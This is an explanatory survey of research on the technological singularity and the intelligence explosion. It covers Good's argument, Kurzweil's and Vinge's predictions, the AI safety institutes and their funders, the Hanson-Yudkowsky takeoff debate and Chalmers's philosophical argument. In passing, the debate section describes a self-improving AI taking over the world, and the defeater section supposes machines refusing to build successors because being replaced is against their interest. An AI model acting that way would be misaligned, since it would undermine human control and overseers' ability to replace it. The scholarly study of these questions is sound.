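# The study of the singularity and the intelligence explosion: researchers, positions and debates

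## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until machines far surpass people at intellectual work. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave the idea its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). "Singularity", or "technological singularity", is a looser term. Many people use it for an intelligence explosion, but others mean the general acceleration of technology, or a time beyond which nobody can predict. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x is undefined at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole.

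The idea that machines might quickly surpass people is older than Good's paper, which added a mechanism by which it could happen. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes in a timeline of early statements.

### Good's argument

Much of the 1965 paper concerns the brain, because Good expected the first machine of this kind to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and wanted a theory of how such circuitry could carry thought. The famous argument takes only three sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

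1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

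Later writers often quote the passage without its final proviso about control.

Good's definition compares the machine with people, so it is not obvious why the machine could improve on itself. Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step in *The Singularity*, a paper that presented the argument to academic philosophers. He argued that if people designed the machine, and it is better at design than they are, then it can design something better than they could, and so better than itself.

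An intelligence explosion requires more than each machine designing a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability and its successors score 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, each gain being half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the series never reaches 2. An explosion requires that the gains not dwindle in this way, a condition that economists later wrote as a growth equation. Good's argument also describes only what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. His belief that someone would build one was a separate forecast.

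Good (1962) gave a clearer idea of the route he had in mind in an earlier version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Development in science would then become "explosive". Good meant that it would be far faster than ever before in any science, and this version involves no infinite growth.

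Good also considered ways the process might fail. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, in which case people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling. Computers would then be superb at retrieving information, and would translate and write poetry quickly but without much inspiration. The hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. Economists and computer scientists still raise this objection, with other examples.

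### Three senses of "singularity"

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted people who use the word "singularity" into three schools. Chalmers lists them with a representative of each: accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vernor Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good).

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. As a technology becomes cheaper, people put more money into it, which raises its growth rate, and when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In *The Singularity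 Is Near* (2005), he extended such trends to technology as a whole and predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He describes the singularity as a period in which change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, mainly because people merge with their machines.

The mathematical term fits this claim badly, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is finite at every date, and its curve has no special point. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upwards moves when the scale of the graph changes. Kurzweil accepts that growth would stay finite, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he calls the term a metaphor. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) is more critical, describing his law as a trend that he offers as proof of an inevitable event.

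Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more interested in what people can know about the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that minds greater than human ones would put the world under new rules, as different from the human past as that past is from the life of animals, and that existing models of the future would then be useless. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already faced "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. He thought AI might bring about this change, but so might computer networks that "wake up", close links with computers that make people superhuman, or biological improvements to the brain. Kurzweil disagrees that the future is so opaque, because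 he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what comes after the singularity.

Good's sense is the feedback loop, and Vinge and Kurzweil each include a version of it. Vinge expected greater minds to create still greater ones on a shorter time scale, and Kurzweil expected machines to redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle. But Kurzweil's curve of accelerating change begins with the origin of life, long before anything could redesign itself. Vinge's wall, the point past which people can't predict the future, would exist even if only one superhuman mind appeared and it never improved.

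One variant of the loop does contain a true singularity. Yudkowsky proposed in 1996 that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are computers, they work faster after each doubling, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's argument. He notes that the laws of physics would stop the doublings at some point, though perhaps far above human speed.

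A person can accept accelerating change while rejecting both the prediction horizon and the self-improvement loop. An economist, for example, might accept Kurzweil's trend and be confident that computing will keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, but expect this to lead to fairly predictable products and doubt that machines will ever do the hard parts of AI research unaided.

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this connection combines the ideas of acceleration and a break. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge pointed out that this account does not include superhuman intellect, and thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Von Neumann came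 closer to Good's idea in his work on machines that build machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that he believed a machine below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while above that level each machine might build a more capable one, and the process could become "explosive".

### The predicted dates

All three men gave dates.

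| Who, and when | Prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines make science "explosive" | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Before 2001 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Period still open |
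| Kurzweil, 2005 | A detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test, so that its intelligence is indistinguishable from a person's | By the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | About 2045 | Not yet due |

Muehlhauser (2016) traced Good's forecasts to their original sources. Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date for the first ultraintelligent machine moved sixteen years later, so the expected wait grew by eight years. This poor record bears on how hard the machine is to build, but it doesn't weaken the conditional argument about what would happen afterwards.

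In his summary, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. The wider range in his text has four years left. He also wrote that if the prediction failed, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Hardware improvement did not level off then. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation.

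Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 depends on an estimate of raw computing power, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. He put the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projected that the new computers built each year would roughly match that capacity in the early 2030s and exceed it a billion times over by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the profound change should require a billion times human capacity rather than parity, which would come more than a decade earlier. It also found that he never compared the pace of software progress with that of hardware, so his argument that the software would be ready in time was incomplete.

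The brain estimates are uncertain too. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, participants guessed that the largest computers fell short of a brain by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, but his 2024 book credits the breakthroughs since then to better algorithms and large amounts of data. If he is right about 2029, it will be partly for reasons he did not give. He has kept both dates, though he told the radio programme Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

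### Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and takeoff

*Superintelligence* is the current word for roughly what Good called ultraintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It differs from *human-level AI*, which can do nearly every intellectual task as well as people can. How far a machine must exceed people to count as superintelligent is a matter of choice, and Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human.

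Speed alone may not produce that gap. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". He thought that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would not arrive at any human insight. A "strongly superhuman" mind would think better as well as faster. The weak kind could still matter a great deal, because many fast copies of a good researcher could do a lot of research, at least where they did not have to wait for experiments.

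*Recursive self-improvement* is repeated improvement in which, unlike in ordinary tuning, each better system is also better at making the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues, following a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, call self-improvement "weak" when a system raises its performance within a fixed method, which brings diminishing returns, and "strong" when the system also improves its ability to improve. In 2026 they judged that no deployed system had convincingly achieved the strong form. Their standard applies to a system that modifies itself, but a loop can also run through a whole company, where AI systems help people design the next model, which then helps with the one after. This *automation of AI research* can begin while people still do part of the work.

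*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of a slow takeoff lasting fifty years, during which some people are still smarter than the machines and can test them, correct them and build institutions around them. Vinge wondered what the world would be like a month or two after the event, "or a day or two". By Kurzweil's dates, takeoff would last about sixteen years.

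### Four questions on which people divide

Disputes about the singularity often confuse separate questions. One is whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Some people may say no because they think machines cannot have minds, others because they expect tight limits on what machines can do. Vinge said that if either view was right, the singularity might never come.

An intelligence explosion could be possible and still be unlikely, because a war, a shortage of some resource, or a decision not to build the machines might prevent it. Vinge was convinced that a ban would only ensure that someone else built them first, because each advance would bring such great military and economic advantages. That is a claim about politics, and a reader can accept Good's reasoning about machines without accepting it.

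Timing involves two separate questions, when human-level AI will arrive and how long the takeoff to superintelligence would last. Evidence about one is of little use in answering the other. A person who expects human-level AI only in 2100 may think that superintelligence would follow within weeks, while a person who expects it in 2030 may foresee decades of gradual improvement.

The three pioneers differed most on whether an explosion would be good, although all of them thought one likely. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought extinction possible, and said such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil expected people to gain longer lives and greater intelligence, but granted that they would also gain more power to destroy. The outcome depends partly on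 how long the takeoff lasts, since a fast one leaves little time to notice and correct mistakes.

Several groups now study these questions, each with its own methods.

| Group | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Philosophers | Is the argument for an intelligence explosion sound, and what must an opponent deny? |
| Independent institutes | How could people make a superintelligence safe before anyone builds one? |
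| Economists | Do improvements in AI get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them? |
| Computer scientists | Can actual AI systems improve AI systems, and where do they get stuck? |
| Forecasters | When will human-level AI arrive, and how long will the takeoff last? |
| Cultural critics | Why do people believe in a singularity, and whom does the belief serve? |

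## How a research community formed outside universities

In the 1990s hardly any university employed people to study what would follow if machines became better than humans at designing machines. People who cared about the question discussed it by email, many of them on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Its contributors included Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky, who had not been to university. Respected scientists had already worried about machines taking control. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. But neither Wiener nor Good left an institution to work on the problem.

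### Institutes and donors

Six organisations have since turned this interest into paid work.

| Organisation | Began | Founders | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | The Atkinses, later Peter Thiel |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | A gift to the university from the author James Martin |
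| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | Tallinn |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | 2014 | The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others | Tallinn, then $10 million from Elon Musk |
| AI Futures Project, United States | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher | Donations |
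| Forethought, Oxford | 2025 | The philosopher William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and two others | Donations |

The Singularity Institute at first aimed to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the institute's programme in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to develop "Friendly AI", a machine whose benevolent motives stay the same as it rewrites itself. They admitted that they were too few to do the research themselves, and hoped to get others working on it through papers, visiting fellowships and a yearly conference.

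That conference, the Singularity Summit, began at Stanford in 2006 with money from Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. It drew many of Kurzweil's readers, although the institute meant something different by "singularity" than he did. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a 2011 transcript in which Yudkowsky joked that a better name for the institute would have been the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He added that Thiel, by then the institute's major donor, thought the claim that technological change was accelerating was plainly wrong. In late 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, a training organisation Kurzweil had co-founded, and renamed itself MIRI the next month.

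Much of the discussion had meanwhile moved to blogs. From 2006, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias, which Bostrom's institute sponsored. In 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning where anyone could post and readers voted on the posts. It became the main place for people without academic jobs to publish arguments about AI.

The Future of Humanity Institute, the only one of the six organisations to have closed, shut in April 2024 after nineteen years. The institute says Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, then decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The two newest groups, Forethought and the AI Futures Project, are not part of any university. Forethought studies how to prepare for an intelligence explosion and models how fast one might go. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts and is best known for the scenario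 "AI 2027".

Most of the money now comes from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI in less than two years, starting in January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Depending on a few donors is risky because their money can disappear suddenly. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a major source of grants in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved that November when his exchange went bankrupt.

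People from this community also helped start the companies that now build the most capable AI, so they may have brought closer the dangerous intelligence explosion they wanted to prevent. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviews the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it. Torres argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the movement, and that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first funding. Torres thinks the profit motive explains at most half of why those companies exist.

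### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. They debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. MIRI later published the posts, the debate transcript and a summary by Kaj Sotala as an ebook, which is 730 pages long according to Haggstrom (2013).

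Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machines eventually to do most of the world's intellectual work, but they disagreed about how widely people would share in the change. Yudkowsky expected a *local* takeoff, which he described as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, which the debaters called "foom", one small team builds an AI that can improve itself, and within perhaps weeks or even hours the AI is strong enough to take over the world. Hanson expected a *distributed* takeoff, in which growth speeds up enormously across the whole economy because thousands of firms copy, sell and build on one another's improvements.

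Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself, uses each to speed up the next, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never pulled ahead of anyone, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of makers and users.

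Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Suppose a firm produces 1% of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside. Making its staff 50% more productive then raises its total rate of progress by only half a per cent. Engelbart's tools helped people think but could not think for them. If the tool is a mind that can do research, the firm no longer needs the world's other engineers, and almost all of its progress can feed back into the next round. The debate is largely about whether an AI's own work would supply most of its improvement or whether most would still come from outside.

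Hanson looked at how far the pioneers of earlier transitions had displaced everyone else. The first humans replaced all their rivals. The first farmers supplied only about 20–50% of the later population in Europe and parts of Africa, because the locals learned to farm too. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied its share of descendants by less than 2.5, though it gained more in wealth. He thought the pioneers' advantage shrank because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another's goods. This trend comes from a handful of cases, and it applies to AI only if developers can learn from one another as farmers did.

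Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects could easily trade improvements. Each project of the time wrote most of its own code, so he compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. Two AIs that had each learned what an apple is might store the idea so differently that neither could use the other's version. An AI would then find it easier to improve its own code than to trade improvements. Hanson answered that new industries usually start with little sharing. The first car makers ignored common standards, but suppliers, filling stations and repair shops later grew up around shared designs. He argued that anyone who works alone gives up the improvements everyone else is sharing, and needs a huge advantage to make up for it.

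They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly *content*, the many separate things a mind knows and can do. He took this view partly from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that machines learn slowly because they know so little. In Lenat's Cyc project, people were entering everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson compared a mind to a city, where a better street plan matters little compared with everything people have built there.

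Yudkowsky put more weight on *architecture*, the overall design. Chimpanzees seem to have mostly the same brain areas as humans, but a human brain is about four times as large, and four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can. If one mind gains that much from size, an AI that could make good use of more hardware might outdo billions of people who can only talk to one another. Hanson suspected that chimpanzees' lack of social instincts explained much of the difference. He also cited economics research finding that most innovation consists of small gains.

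Hanson conceded to the 2011 audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the possibility, which he called a small chance worth protecting against. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of the factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead, such as the number of competitors and how easily information leaks between them, and added others, chiefly how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. Neither changed his position on the main question. Yudkowsky called their continued disagreement embarrassing, because a theorem by Robert Aumann implies that two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot keep disagreeing.

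Later progress in AI did not settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson either. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general design could succeed without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that general tools had long produced superhuman results on narrow tasks. Yudkowsky has since said that deep learning improved faster and earlier than even he had argued. After the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still thought a local takeoff very unlikely.

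Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Their design is fairly simple and general, as Yudkowsky would expect, but their abilities come from an enormous body of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. The idea that powerful AI could be built in a basement now looks like the weakest part of Yudkowsky's picture. According to Transformer, OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, a year after Google introduced the underlying design, and by 2025 training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had expected that software would be the bottleneck and that there might already be a glut of hardware when powerful AI arrived. Part of that argument still holds, because the chips used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

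Hanson's view depends on developers learning from one another, but from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. By his own list of factors, one company is more likely to pull far ahead when there are fewer leaks.

### A study of the community

The debaters knew each other well and shared many assumptions. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, led an outside study of their community with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. An epistemic culture is a research community's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. The study covers AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI, and especially people in the field who worry about human extinction.

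Ahmed described the method in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund's grants to see who did this work. They then examined the community's websites and favourite books, and Ahmed interviewed some of its members. They found that recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and that many had read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed seemed earnest, and some liked the other members' company more than the doctrines. A study of this kind can show how a community's habits fit together, but not whether its beliefs are false or how many members hold each one.

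The summary that Princeton CITP gives of the research names four places where the community produces and spreads its ideas:

- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice bring people in. The careers site 80,000 Hours, for example, recommends problems that are important, solvable and neglected. It told readers that AI safety was all three. Ahmed objects that, with so much money arriving, the field is no longer neglected.
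- **Forecasting.** Surveys and predictions turn worries about the future into dates and percentages, which journalists and officials can repeat.
- **Research papers.** Members often post these online without formal peer review, and others build on them quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for essays or technical work on questions that they choose.

The idea of a sudden takeoff spread through blog posts in 2008 and then through LessWrong. Yudkowsky developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that MIRI published itself. AI Impacts included a question on how likely an intelligence explosion was in its survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI risk in 2023. It had earlier recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments on such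 questions.

This supports Ahmed's claim that the four activities reinforce one another, since the same question came up in all of them and a few donors funded much of the work. Criticism can also spread this way. Quintin Pope won one of the contest's two top prizes for an essay arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden leap in AI abilities.

### The charge of insularity

Critics say that the community talks mostly to itself. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers, company staff and grant-makers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live together, date one another or have worked for the same few organisations. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Ahmed adds,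 in Hendrix, that some people on the forums advised others not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Outsiders can't take funding into account when they judge research if they don't know who paid for it.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He looked for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the result. None of the papers mentioned any of these, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. He looked only at alignment papers, so the result does not show whether the rest of machine learning does any better.

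The community replies that universities did not want the work. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to convert them to a religion. Slow publication is another reason to stay outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in this field. Bostrom's institute closed after nearly two decades in a university, which suggests that even a long-standing place there could be insecure.

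This explains why the community formed separately, but it is a weaker reason for it to stay separate. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Even when journals are slow, researchers can pay outsiders to check important results and can state who funded the work.

The further charge of groupthink, that members all come to believe the same things, has less support. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with people in the field, found them more divided than an outsider might expect. The interviewer had asked them to give their own views and not defer to others, which may have brought out more disagreement than they usually express. MIRI also published, at great length, the arguments of Hanson, whom Yudkowsky called the strongest critic of a local takeoff. But Hanson had shared a blog with Yudkowsky and was a research associate of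 Bostrom's institute. The field could therefore argue fiercely about how fast a takeoff would be and still rarely hear from people who think the whole question is a mistake.

One such outsider, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo, complained in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that most researchers asked how to give a superintelligence the right goals and took for granted the economic system in which companies would build it.

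Some of the critics also had trouble getting published. The editors of the *First Monday* issue that carried Ahmed's study told Hendrix that they had collected papers on power in AI that other venues had rejected or found too negative. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. The editors wanted this review to be supportive, and it may have improved the papers, but critics of AI safety complain about this kind of arrangement.

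### How many people work on this

Stephen McAleese made the best recent estimate of the field's size by listing its organisations and estimating the staff of each. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published that September, put AI safety at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400. The number has probably risen since September 2025, because interest was growing quickly. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had increased about twentyfold in three years.

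Nobody seems to have counted the people who study intelligence explosions, and McAleese's figure for AI safety staff is only a rough proxy. Most of those staff work on other things, such as stopping chatbots from giving dangerous instructions or finding out how today's models work internally, and many would have the same job even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. The figure also leaves out people outside AI safety who study the subject, including Hanson and most of the economists who model whether AI could speed up its own improvement.

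## How philosophers argue for and against an intelligence explosion

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s and at first believed the idea was his own. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit led to his 2010 paper. Few academics had joined the discussion by then. Chalmers pointed out that even though Good was an eminent academic, his 1965 article received little appreciation at the time. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off. He gave no evidence for this, and the idea's association with internet forums and popular books may also have put them off.

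He thought the neglect was a mistake and tried to correct it by setting out the argument as numbered premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's three premises

The argument uses three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" means superintelligence. It then runs:

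1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had much shorter periods in mind. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

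Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine that produced brilliant science without understanding it would still change the world. He cannot avoid the objection that something nonphysical drives the brain and no machine could copy it in the same way. He sees little evidence for that view but does not rule it out.

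The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation also stops being extendible at some point, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. An opponent could reply that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that humans can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more so. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. The premise is also easier to defend now than it was in 2010, because the systems that have come closest to human-level AI were built with machine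 learning.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is a stricter form of Good's argument. It rests on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and that the best machine they can design scores 110. Because this machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it can design a machine 10% better than their best, which would score 121. The next would score 133. After 49 generations, the score would be more than a hundred times the human one, the kind of gap Chalmers means by superintelligence.

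The thesis fails if returns diminish. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and the scores never reach 122. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to a half, a third and a quarter of 10%, and so on, the scores rise without limit. But they would take more than 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times the human level, which is far too slow to count as an explosion.

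The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers's main evidence that it does is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He thinks the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, yet Turing helped to produce the computer and the average person would have produced nothing of importance.

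All these numbers depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Replacing the scores with their logarithms would make the same machines' percentage gains shrink with each generation. Chalmers accepts that the argument works only for scales that fit ordinary judgements about intelligence reasonably well. People disagree about whether any single scale could fit those judgements for machines very unlike humans.

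He therefore gives a second version that does not mention intelligence and so needs no general scale of it. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that program even better. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as the ability to do science. This raises a new question about which other abilities would improve. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness, although very good designers might be able to create happy systems if they chose to.

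### What counts as a defeater

In this argument, a *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motives, as when people lose interest in building such machines or prevent others from doing so. Machines might also refuse to build their successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they see that being replaced is not in their interest.

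The definition of a defeater doesn't cover everything that would prevent a singularity. If it did, the conclusion would be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents one. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because a machine that cannot design anything better than itself lacks the ability, which makes the third premise false. Chalmers admits that a lack of resources is harder to classify, since it could count either as an obstacle to using an ability or as a sign that the ability was never there.

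He thought that motives were the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Vinge thought a ban would fail for the same reason, but nobody had tested this guess about governments.

### The symposium of 2012

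The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues in 2012 to replies to Chalmers. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, recounts in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers planned the project at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson. Twenty-six articles came in, from philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist, an economist and others. By Chalmers's count, about four firmly expected a singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were firmly sceptical. Many contributors were invited, so the count is a poor guide to academic opinion in general. Only three of the seven firm sceptics discussed Chalmers's premises in detail.

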